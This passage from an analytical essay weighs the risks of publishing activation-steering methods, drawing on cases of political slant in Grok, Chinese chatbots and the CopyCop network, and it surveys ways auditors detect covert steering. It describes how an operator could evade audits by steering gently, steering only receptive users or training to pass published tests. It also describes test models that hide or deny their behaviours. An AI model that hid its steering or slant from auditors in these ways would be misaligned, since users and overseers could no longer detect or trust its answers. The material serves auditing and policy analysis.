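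Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that they exaggerate the risk because a government can ban foreign models, as China has done, and because courts and laws such as the EU's AI Act restrict manipulation in democracies. They reply that laws protect people only where a state is willing and able to enforce them, and that in the United States the First Amendment might protect a company that slants its own model.

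Ball and Hackemann also discuss the opposite objection, that alignment research should stop because it treats adults as unable to choose what they read. On this view, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) are insurance against censorship. Ball and Hackemann oppose halting this research because models without safeguards can harm vulnerable users and help criminals.

Their evidence shows that owners and governments already use alignment techniques to control information. It doesn't show that publishing better techniques increases this control. Whether it does depends on what each misuser lacks. They focus on companies and states and set aside outsiders who adapt other people's models, because outsiders have fewer resources and less reach. A release decision has to consider these outsiders too, because they depend most on what others publish.

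### The company that owns the model

In 2025, xAI changed the politics of its chatbot Grok, mostly by editing the system prompt. In early July, the company added instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" (Fortune, 2025) and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that the chatbot could substantiate.

The *New York Times* measured the effect, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. Reporters used xAI's API to run Grok with system prompts from different dates, and asked each version 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with a July prompt it named the left. A business version that lacked these instructions gave much more neutral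 answers, which suggests that the prompts caused most of the slant.

The prompts did not give xAI precise control. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved right, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the *Times* article quoted by FlowingData (2025). That same week, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Ball and Hackemann trace this to the prompt changes. xAI blamed an update to "an upstream code path" (software that runs before the model answers), according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. None of these accounts mentions activation steering.

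On two other occasions, xAI said or implied that one employee had acted alone. In February, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that a co-founder blamed an unapproved prompt change. In May, an employee added a claim about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt, and Grok repeated the claim publicly until xAI removed it from the prompt.

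An owner like xAI already has the weights, the computers, the engineers and the audience. A steering vector might have changed the answers on social issues that the prompt failed to change. It could also have caused new problems, since steering against one attribute often shifts others. The company did not need a new paper to try this, because the basic method has been public since 2023.

The more worrying attraction for an owner is that steering is easier to hide than a prompt. The *Times* could reconstruct Grok's earlier behaviour because it had the earlier prompts. xAI responded to the July scandal by publishing the new prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub. A steering vector would not appear in a published prompt, so an owner could show the public a neutral prompt and still run a slanted model. Again, an owner with competent engineers could already do this.

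### The state that can command the company

The Chinese government controls chatbots mainly by setting requirements for companies. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China regulate each stage of development. The standard took effect in November 2025. Companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

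Before collecting training data from a source, a company must examine a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company can't use the source. It must also filter all its training data, for example with keywords or classifiers. For training, the standard suggests building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers and using it to improve the model, or fine-tuning on specially labelled safety data. At least 90% of the model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed types of risk.

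Some of these risks are ordinary safety concerns, and the state uses the same procedures for political ones. Ball and Hackemann cite 2024 reporting that the internet regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half the refusal prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has also created a "mainstream values corpus" for training.

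Companies add filters outside the model. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* describes keyword filters that force users to restart a conversation when a banned name or topic comes up. Ball and Hackemann recount that *Financial Times* journalists watched a chatbot called Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, which suggests that a filter caught the finished text. The documented Chinese methods are data filtering, post-training, refusal sets and output filters. There is no public evidence of activation steering.

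The state can order all of this, but it usually doesn't build the models, so it has to rely on companies to comply and on tests to check that they have. Because companies can use any technique that passes the tests, a new steering method would help the state only by making compliance cheaper or less damaging to the product.

*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* documents this damage. It put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. The questions came from censored social media events, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. Chinese models refused more often, wrote shorter answers and made more errors. The gaps narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that censorship caused at least part of them.

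Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some Chinese officials hesitate to regulate too much in case the country falls behind. Under the standard, companies should answer all questions except those that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content.

A censoring state would therefore value a method that suppressed one subject and left the rest of the model intact. Ordinary steering vectors do this poorly, because steering towards refusal tends to make a model refuse innocent requests too. A method that steers only in a chosen context would be more useful to a censor, so its developers have more reason to worry about censorship than developers of methods that adjust tone.

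States can also influence foreign models without any access to them. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* study which found that Chinese state media enters the training data of AI models and can influence their answers about China. According to the article, GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. It also reports that Meta's Oversight Board found models from four American companies more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech. A state can achieve some of this by publishing a great deal of text, which withholding a steering method would not prevent.

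### The outside operator using open weights

Outsiders have no model of their own and no authority over anyone else's. CopyCop, a Russian influence network, shows how such a group can still operate. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 websites the network created in the first nine months of 2025, most of them posing as local news outlets. The security company attributes them to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. It believes he has support from a Moscow think tank and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which reportedly helped pay for his AI servers.

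CopyCop uses a language model to rewrite articles from real news outlets. Some of the published pages still contain the model's replies to its instructions, such as statements that its knowledge ends in January 2023 and that the supplied text is unclear. Partly from these slips, Recorded Future concludes that the operators probably run one of two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Other developers had modified these versions to refuse less and posted them online for anyone to download.

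The evidence therefore suggests that CopyCop used a downloaded model with instructions in the prompt. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that no good models existed for amplifying Russian news, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune on. Recorded Future doesn't show that he completed this training. It mentions abliteration, a technique that removes the direction linked to refusal from a model's weights, as one way to make an uncensored model, but doesn't establish that the makers of either version used it. It also reports no activation steering by CopyCop.

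Abliteration still matters to a release decision because it is closely related to steering, and people have released abliterated models as ordinary downloads that operators can use without understanding activations. Publishing a finished partisan model would help a group like CopyCop much more than publishing equations, because CopyCop seems to prefer ready-made tools and had trouble getting even those to produce properly formatted output.

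Dougan's complaint is some evidence that prompts alone did not satisfy a real propagandist. A partisan steering vector might have given him the slant he wanted without TASS's help. But the text probably did not limit his campaign. Of 35 websites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished news. Sympathetic influencers used social media to spread the network's original stories, which included deepfake videos, fabricated dossiers and interviews with invented whistleblowers. The rewritten articles mainly made the websites look like real newspapers, and making the articles more partisan could make the websites less convincing.

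### Do prompts and fine-tuning already suffice?

Developers often reply that their method adds little because it needs access to a model's internals. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) make this argument about a method that adds a steering vector at randomly chosen tokens. They acknowledge the risk of reversal but note that the method requires access to the activations and to a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into more interpretable features. They say it therefore does "not enable new attacks on deployed black-box systems", meaning products that show users only text.

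This is true of customers of closed models, but it excludes few of the misusers who matter. xAI has full access to Grok, a Chinese company has full access to the model that its government regulates, and CopyCop runs open weights on its own servers. Needing an autoencoder isn't much of an obstacle either, since researchers have published some for popular open models, including the two in this experiment.

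An outsider who needs open weights might have to use a weaker model than the best closed one, but this may not be a serious handicap for persuasion. Llama 3.1 8B became as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model, after researchers added a method for selecting its replies.

The claim that prompts are already enough has more support. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that only three of the models tested, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, refused a significant number of requests for such content. The models tested are old, and companies may have tightened their safeguards since, but anyone who downloaded an old open-weight model can still use it.

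Fine-tuning can also give a model a political slant. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, most of which scored left of centre. He then moved models to chosen positions on the political spectrum by fine-tuning them on modest amounts of political text. A method for making a permanently partisan model has therefore been public for years.

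Eshraghi and colleagues' own results partly contradict the idea that prompts make steering redundant. They tried to reduce toxicity and to make text express fear or sadness, using Llama 3.1 8B and a small Gemma model. Their method beat a carefully written instruction in five of the six combinations of model and task. In Llama, steering half of the tokens achieved more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering every token, and generally harmed fluency less. Even when a published method works better than a prompt, it may give attackers nothing new against closed products.

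These results concern emotion and abuse, as scored by automatic classifiers. On manipulation, steering had no clear advantage over prompting in Bas and Novak's tests. Nobody has shown that a steered chatbot persuades more people than a prompted one. So the reply is probably right for most current methods, though for a different reason from the one developers usually give. A misuser can access the model's internals easily enough but has little reason to steer the model.

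The general reply is weakest for methods that resist users' attempts to talk a chatbot out of its role, as Kirk and colleagues' vector did, or that work better when combined with a prompt. A developer whose method has one of these advantages can't rely on that reply and needs to estimate how much the advantage adds.

### A worked example

Suppose an outside operator has $100,000 to make people more favourable to a policy by having a chatbot talk to them. The operator can use a plain prompt or a new steering vector. Most of the inputs are assumptions, chosen to make the comparison easy to follow:

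- Bringing one person into a real conversation costs $2, through advertising or payment. For comparison, a nine-minute conversation at the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid costs £1.80.
- Computing costs $0.02 per conversation.
- Writing and testing a prompt costs $100 of staff time.
- Making and tuning the vector costs $2,000 if its developers publish the method and code, and $20,000 if the operator has to work it out alone.
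- The prompted chatbot moves people by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale, and 40% of the change lasts. These two figures come from separate experiments on other chatbots.
- The steered chatbot is 10% more persuasive, at 3.85 points, and the same share lasts.

The calculation has two steps:

conversations = (budget − setup cost) / cost per conversation

lasting change = conversations × immediate effect × share that lasts

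The result is in person-points, where one person-point means that one person's view has moved by one point. With the prompt, the operator can pay for 49,455 conversations:

(100,000 − 100) / 2.02 ≈ 49,455

49,455 × 3.5 × 0.40 ≈ 69,200 person-points

With the published vector, there is money for slightly fewer conversations, but each has more effect:

(100,000 − 2,000) / 2.02 ≈ 48,515

48,515 × 3.85 × 0.40 ≈ 74,700 person-points

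If the developers had not published the method, using it would have required the operator to spend $20,000 on setup, and the operator would have reached only about 61,000 person-points. The operator would have done better with the prompt, which reaches 69,200. With the published method the operator reaches 74,700, so the marginal uplift from the release is about 5,500 person-points, an increase of 8%.

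In a country with 50 million voters, the whole campaign moves average opinion by about 0.0015 points. The release accounts for about 0.0001 of that.

Improving one input at a time by a factor of two shows which inputs affect the total most. Each row starts from the steered chatbot's 74,700 person-points.

| Change | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Computing costs half as much | +0.5% |
| Setup costs half as much | +1% |
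| Finding each participant costs half as much | +98% |
| The immediate effect doubles | +100% |
| Twice as much of the effect lasts | +100% |

The low cost that makes these methods look alarming hardly matters at this budget. Cost matters more to someone with very little money, but there it favors the prompt over the vector. An operator with $5,000 would get about 3,400 person-points from the prompt and only 2,300 from the vector, because setting up the vector would use up 40% of the budget.

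Unlike the total, the uplift depends mostly on the ratio of the two chatbots' persuasive effects. The price of an audience and the persistence of the effect cancel out because they apply equally to both chatbots. If the vector were 50% more persuasive than the prompt, the uplift would be 47%. If it were no more persuasive, the uplift would be zero, because the operator would keep using the prompt. The vector has to be about 2% more persuasive to repay its setup cost. The ratio of persuasive effects is also the only input that no experiment has measured, so a trial comparing steered and prompted chatbots would be more useful for a release decision than a better estimate of cost.

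The owner of a popular chatbot has very different numbers. Suppose ten million users discuss politics with it anyway, so the audience costs nothing. A vector that is 10% more persuasive than a prompt then adds:

10,000,000 × 0.35 × 0.40 = 1,400,000 person-points

That is about 250 times what the outside operator gains. But the owner could easily afford to develop the method alone for $20,000. Publication would save the owner $18,000 and add nothing to the opinion change, unless the company would never have thought of the idea. The same applies to a state that commands such a company. Release therefore adds the least for the misusers who could do the most damage, and more for outsiders, who have a much smaller audience.

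The example leaves out secrecy. A newspaper that exposes a partisan prompt could end an owner's campaign early, while a vector that stayed hidden for longer would reach more people. That extra reach could easily outweigh a 10% difference in persuasiveness. Secrecy would not help an outside operator whose money runs out before anyone notices the campaign.

The calculation also covers only one release at a time, while Ball and Hackemann worry about a toolkit that keeps improving. If ten successive releases each added 8% to what an operator could do before, the operator would have more than twice the original effect, even though each developer could truthfully say their own method added little. Some of those improvements would spread even without a release, through rediscovery or leaks. A developer can account for the rest by comparing the method with what was available a few years ago as well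 as with the latest tools.

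## Checking whether covert steering can be detected

The harm from releasing a steering method depends partly on how easily others can detect its use. Publishing the method can make detection easier, because auditors who know how a steering vector works can look for one, and can even use the vector itself as a detector. But a journalist who can only type questions into a chatbot cannot use the vector. Developers who count easier detection as a benefit of release therefore need to know which defenders have enough access to use what they publish.

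### What outputs, system prompts and weights reveal

An auditor who sees only a chatbot's answers may be able to show that they are slanted, but not where the slant comes from. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a short proof. Suppose people ask a chatbot about a new regulation. The original model stresses the protection of consumers in half of its answers and the costs to business in the other half, and the provider wants it to stress costs 80% of the time. While the model runs, the provider's software can multiply each probability by the target divided by the original:

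costs: 0.5 × (0.8 / 0.5) = 0.8

protection: 0.5 × (0.2 / 0.5) = 0.2

The provider could instead train a different model that produces the 80–20 split without any adjustment. Users could not tell the two systems apart, no matter how many questions they asked. The calculation works for any target, as long as the original model could produce every answer in it.

The proof covers adjustments to token probabilities. Camargo argues that hidden prompts and activation steering create the same ambiguity, but offers no evidence that any provider secretly steers its chatbot.

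All four sources of slant in the table can change a chatbot's answers. They differ in where else an auditor could find them.

| Source of the slant | Visible in the system prompt | Visible in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | Yes, by comparison with an earlier copy |
| Steering vector built into the model | No | Yes, by comparison with an earlier copy |
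| Steering vector added while the model runs | No | No |

The system prompt is the easiest to check because it is ordinary text, and users can sometimes trick a chatbot into revealing it. The last row is the hardest case because the vector would be in the software that runs the model, so even inspecting the real weights would not reveal it.

### Comparing answers over time

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, test whether a chatbot's answers have shifted since an earlier date. They adapted a method that other researchers had built to check whether a service was using a copied system prompt. It needs only the chatbot's answers:

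1. The auditor writes a few open questions on a sensitive subject. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write theirs, and asked for questions that would reveal someone's outlook indirectly.
2. The auditor puts each question to the chatbot several times, because the answers vary by chance, and stores the results.
3. At a later date, the auditor asks the same questions again.
4. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor averages the lists for each date and calculates how closely the two averages match.
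5. A program shuffles the answers to each question randomly between the two dates and recalculates the match, many times over.

If the chatbot has not changed, the dates are arbitrary labels and shuffling them makes little difference. The test therefore counts how often chance alone produces a match as poor as the real one:

p = (shuffles with a match as poor as the real one, or poorer) / (all shuffles)

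If only 4 shuffles in 1,000 do so, p is 0.004. Kröger and Barkett report a change whenever p is below 0.05.

They simulated slant by editing system prompts. Some edits assigned the model a religion. Others assigned it a belief in a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and told it to let this belief guide its answers without mentioning it. The questions covered general politics and never asked about the theory, but the test was still right in 98% to 100% of the conspiracy comparisons, depending on the model, and in 95% to 98% of the religious ones. It gave five false alarms in the 196 comparisons where nothing had changed. It also got all 50 comparisons right with the long system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4, though these used only one slanted version of that prompt.

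Even a spelling mistake in the system prompt can trigger an alarm, so someone still has to read the answers to see whether the change has anything to do with politics. An auditor who checks 20 subjects every week at the 0.05 threshold can also expect about one false alarm a week from a chatbot that never changes.

The method also needs a baseline from before any steering, so a chatbot slanted since its launch would pass every time. When a provider replaces the whole model, the answers will change for many reasons unrelated to steering. Kröger and Barkett did not test a steering vector, but one that changed the text as much as their prompts did should also be detected.

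### Asking for the same thing about both sides

An auditor can use mirrored requests without an earlier record of a chatbot's answers. The auditor asks the chatbot to do the same task for two opposing subjects and compares the results. Phan and colleagues built 50 such pairs, including socialism versus capitalism, Obama versus Reagan, and gun control versus Second Amendment rights. They asked models to argue both for and against each subject.

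In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 answered a request to criticise Christianity with a long list of harms. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered to criticise particular doctrines and movements. Someone who saw only one of these answers might think it reasonable.

Another language model scores the answers in two ways. For sentiment consistency, it compares the two answers for unequal framing, using a list of 38 techniques such as quoting only convenient facts or singling out an opponent's most embarrassing supporters. For helpfulness consistency, it rates how fully each answer does what the user asked. A chatbot that hedges everything can score well on sentiment consistency but will score badly on helpfulness, while one that argues whatever the user wants can score well on helpfulness but will score badly on sentiment consistency.

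The scores below are invented to show how this works. A chatbot has written a criticism of each subject, and a judge has given 0, 1 or 2 points for helpfulness and for equal framing.

| Pair (left-wing subject / right-wing subject) | Helpfulness, left | Helpfulness, right | Equal framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialism / capitalism | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Obama / Reagan | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Gun control / gun rights | 1 | 2 | 1 |
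| Higher taxes / lower taxes | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The chatbot earns 3 of 8 points for framing, or 38%, and 13 of 16 for helpfulness, or 81%. All three missing helpfulness points come from criticisms of left-wing subjects, which suggests that the chatbot protects the left. But if each gap were equally likely to go either way, all three would fall on the same side a quarter of the time:

2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

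The probability of ten gaps all falling on the same side by chance would be about 0.002. So a user with one or two suspicious answers has little evidence, while an auditor with hundreds can have a lot.

The helpfulness score can also hide slant, because Phan and colleagues average it over all the answers. The chatbot in the example would still get 81% if the missing points were spread evenly across both sides. An auditor looking for slant should therefore report the average for each side separately.

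None of the leading models Phan and colleagues tested did well on framing. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest sentiment consistency, at 47%, and the newer Grok 4.3 had the lowest, at 25%. They also found that leading models often answered political questions much like a model told to seem neutral while pushing users towards one side. Low scores are therefore poor evidence that a company has steered its model on purpose. Comparing a model's scores with its earlier ones, or with those of similar models, would be more informative.

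### Training the inconsistency away

Phan and colleagues also used the scores to train a more even-handed model. For each framing topic, they generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer. A judge placed the model's answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5, and answers in the middle received the highest reward. They multiplied this reward by a rating for helpfulness, so a balanced answer that avoided the question received little or no reward. On other training prompts, they rewarded only helpfulness.

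They applied this to Qwen3-14B with LoRA and about 1,000 prompts. Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than those of every leading model in the comparison. On a separate test of whether a model treats requests from opposing sides alike, the trained model's score rose from 82% to 98%. One model judged the answers during training and a different one judged the final results, which reduces the risk that the gains reflect only how the training judge scores answers.

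Anthropic's public system prompt for even-handedness did not achieve the same thing. It improved Claude models' framing but reduced their helpfulness by about as much.

The trained model is only as balanced as its sample answers. If the left-leaning samples are mild and the right-leaning ones extreme, the midpoint will be slanted. The topics are mostly American, and the test covers single answers instead of whole conversations.

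Like a steering vector, this training could also be used to slant a model. Someone could move the highest reward from the middle of the scale towards one side and produce a model that is helpful, polite and consistently slanted. A dishonest provider could also train a model to pass the published prompts while staying slanted on other subjects. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, warn that vendors may train for the tests they expect without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors can publish their method but keep some of their prompts secret.

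### Models answer auditors differently

A chatbot may answer an auditor differently than it answers ordinary users, even if nobody designed it to. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ strongly, changing only how the person asking introduced themselves. For 30 of the questions, they also asked the models which answer that person wanted to hear.

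| Introduction | Model's answer is closer to Democrats' | Model expects the asker to want the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% of questions | 75% of the time |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% | 87% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% | 19% |

With no introduction, the models behaved as though someone fairly left-wing was asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to describe this person, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. By their main measure, the conservative introduction shifted answers eight times as far as the progressive one. This is partly because models that already lean left have little room to move further left.

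The models may have treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but argue that it can't explain why the models expected a Democratic answer when nobody had mentioned a party. Under either explanation, an auditor can't use a single score from a standard questionnaire to describe what a conservative user will read.

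Even a user's choice of words can reveal their politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) compared questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in fewer than 1%.

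Mirrored requests can be hard to interpret because the chatbot may adapt its answers to the user's apparent politics. A person who asks for a criticism of gun control sounds conservative, while one who asks for a criticism of gun rights sounds progressive. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying the asker's stated identity and reporting how much the results change. Comparisons over time are less vulnerable to this problem because the auditor asks identically worded questions on both dates.

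A provider could also exploit the difference. Camargo describes a hypothetical system that steers more strongly when a user's profile suggests they will be receptive. An auditor who tests this system with a new account and a list of survey questions might never see the slant.

### Written reasoning can leave out the real cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor who reads it can still miss the slant. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model's stated reason for rejecting one application was the applicant's debts, and its stated reason for approving the other was that good credit outweighed the same debts. It never gave religion as a reason.

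Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When an applicant's religion changed the decision, the model cited it only 12.4% of the time.

Their automated test finds such cases without a list of suspected biases. A language model reads a sample of applications and suggests details that might matter. The software then creates pairs of applications that differ in one detail and checks whether the decisions differ more than expected by chance. Another model checks whether the reasoning mentions that detail. If the reasoning mentions it in no more than 30% of the changed decisions, the researchers count the bias as unverbalised.

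To see whether their method could catch deliberate manipulation, Arcuschin and colleagues put secret biases into the system prompt of Gemma 3 27B and told the model not to reveal them. The test found 34 of the 40 biases and identified the direction of each one it found. This is encouraging for auditors without inside access, though the test can find only biases that the method's first model suggests. The test covered yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs and university places. Arcuschin and colleagues say the method could work for open-ended answers if a suitable score replaced the decision, but political slant in a long answer would be harder to score reliably.

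### Using steering vectors as detectors

A steering vector points from text without an attribute towards text with it, so it can also measure how much of the attribute is present. The calculation multiplies each activation by the matching number in the vector and adds up the results:

score = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + …

The toy politeness vector from earlier was (2, 0, −1). The average activations for polite texts, (2, 1, 0), score 4, and those for rude texts, (0, 1, 1), score −1. A simple detector could classify any text that scores above the midpoint, 1.5, as polite.

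Beaglehole and colleagues calculate scores like this at every layer and train a second predictor to combine them. On HaluEval, a test of whether an answer contains made-up information, their detector was right 93.8% of the time using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o, a much larger model, was right 65.2% of the time when asked to judge the same texts. Llama 3.1 8B was right 60.0% of the time when asked directly, so its activations contained information missing from its answers.

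The advantage varied with the task. For toxic messages, they used the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Their best detectors scored 0.73 with the 8B model and 0.75 with a 70B model, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for a classifier built for that test. For untruthful statements, the 8B detector did slightly worse than GPT-4o. The comparison with GPT-4o also favours the detectors, because they were trained on labelled examples of each task while GPT-4o received only instructions.

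None of these tests covered political slant. The closest evidence comes from Tam's partisan direction, which separated Republican from Democratic tweets well, but partly because the two parties' tweets were about different topics.

An outsider can use such a detector on a closed chatbot's answers by running the text through an open model. This measures the text, as a human reader or a judge model would, and can't show what happened inside the chatbot. Even with access to the activations, a high score doesn't prove steering. In the toy model, steering activations of (1, 1, 1) at a strength of 0.5 raises their score from 1 to 3.5, but a naturally polite text can score 4.

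To find the steering itself, an auditor needs activations recorded from the live system and a trusted copy of the weights. Running the same text through the copy gives the unsteered activations, h. At the layer where the operator adds the vector, subtraction reveals it:

h′ − h = αv

Without the unsteered activations, the auditor has to estimate them. *Steering Awareness* derives how strongly a vector would then stand out:

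signal = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here Σ describes how activations normally vary from one text to another. The signal doubles when the steering strength doubles, and it is larger when the vector points in a direction where activations normally vary little. An operator can therefore hide by steering gently, and may lose little influence by doing so. In Kirk's trials, people became most attached to the chatbot at half the maximum strength.

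The formula also assumes that the auditor knows which vector to look for. If developers publish a vector, auditors with inside access can search for it, but an operator who uses other examples to make a different vector may go undetected.

Steering can also help auditors find problems that training has put into the weights. *AuditBench* is a set of models with hidden behaviours that they deny when asked. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), an automated investigator found 42% to 44% of these behaviours without steering. When it could steer the model towards honesty with a new vector, it found 83% to 91%. The benchmark's original honesty vector had produced only 35% to 39%, which is worse than no steering. Publishing a better vector or recipe can therefore help auditors considerably.

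Cyberey and colleagues use steering to check what a model's decisions depend on. They remove explicit signs of gender or race from the text, push the model's activations towards one group and then the other, and see whether the decision changes. In simulated court cases, credit checks, college admissions and medical diagnoses, this often revealed substantial bias where changing the words in the input had shown little. They have published their code, but running it requires access to the model's activations.

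### What users, regulators and owners can establish

A user can put mirrored requests to a chatbot in separate new conversations and compare the answers. A large difference between them is a reason for suspicion, and many users who pool their results could show a pattern. But they can't tell whether the difference comes from the training data, a hidden prompt or a steering vector. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can investigate further because they control the prompt and software and can inspect the activations.

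A regulator can run the same tests on a larger scale, using secret prompts, accounts that resemble different kinds of users, and a record of answers from the day a chatbot launches. These tests can show that a chatbot treats two sides unequally, or that its answers changed between two dates. To identify the cause, the regulator needs the system prompt, the weights and the software that runs the model, and has to confirm that the public is using the same versions. Camargo discusses cryptographic attestation as a way to confirm this, in which secure hardware provides signed evidence of the program it is running.

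A chatbot's owner can inspect the whole system and compare the live version with an approved one to catch unauthorised changes by employees, such as those xAI blamed for some of Grok's answers. But an owner who ordered the slant has no reason to report it, and outsiders can't tell from the chatbot's answers whether the owner's denial is true.

These checks work least well on an operator like CopyCop, which runs its own model and publishes only finished articles. Outsiders can't query that model, so auditors can't compare its answers over time or send it mirrored requests. Investigators depend on other clues, such as replies from the model that CopyCop left in some articles.

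## How the life sciences decide what to publish

If outsiders can't reliably detect misuse, more depends on what developers publish. Biologists have faced the same choice about what to publish since the 1970s, and the United States has written unusually detailed rules for it. The rules mainly control which experiments the government pays for. Officials can ask a journal to hold back a finished paper, but they rarely have, and editors can refuse if the research is unclassified.

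### From Asilomar to the Fink report

In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

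They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines still apply in amended form, though NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement that would cover all biohazards.

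The Asilomar conference changed how scientists did experiments but left them free to publish the results. The participants worried about accidents and mostly set aside deliberate misuse, which became a much bigger concern after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001.

In a 2004 report, a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed a review system for research that could help an attacker. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) traces the usual definition of dual-use research of concern to this report. The definition covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

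The Fink report named seven classes of experiment that local biosafety committees should examine before the work began. It left publication to the judgement of scientists and journals. It also led to the creation of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which adopted its own version of the seven classes in 2007. The table compares the original classes with those in the current US policy, issued in 2026.

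| Fink report, 2004 | US policy, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine |
| Creating resistance to useful drugs | Creating resistance to useful drugs or other treatments, or helping an agent evade detection |
| Making a microbe more harmful | Making an agent's effects more harmful |
| Making a pathogen spread more easily | Making an agent more stable, or easier to transmit or disperse |
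| Changing which species a pathogen infects | Changing which species or tissues an agent infects |
| Helping an agent evade diagnosis or detection | Included with drug resistance |
| Turning an agent or toxin into a weapon | No separate class |
| No separate class | Making a population more susceptible |
| No separate class | Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent |

The list has changed little in 22 years, probably because it describes results rather than techniques. A reviewer doesn't need to predict future laboratory methods to ask whether an experiment might make a virus spread more easily.

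An early test came in 2005, when scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic and published the work in *Science*. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, the scientists added a statement late in revision explaining that the work would help protect public health. Critics questioned whether a benefit mentioned so late had motivated the research.

### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

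In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a substitute for people in flu experiments. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*.

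In December, the NSABB recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The US government passed this recommendation on to the journals as a request. Both journals delayed publication, but their editors wanted the government to find a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them.

Nobody had a workable system for limiting the details to approved recipients. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in many countries and stop those people from passing the details on. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mainly flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

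The researchers had meanwhile voluntarily paused their experiments. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. In *Regulating Dangerous Research*, Yandell links it to the new US rules that followed in February 2013.

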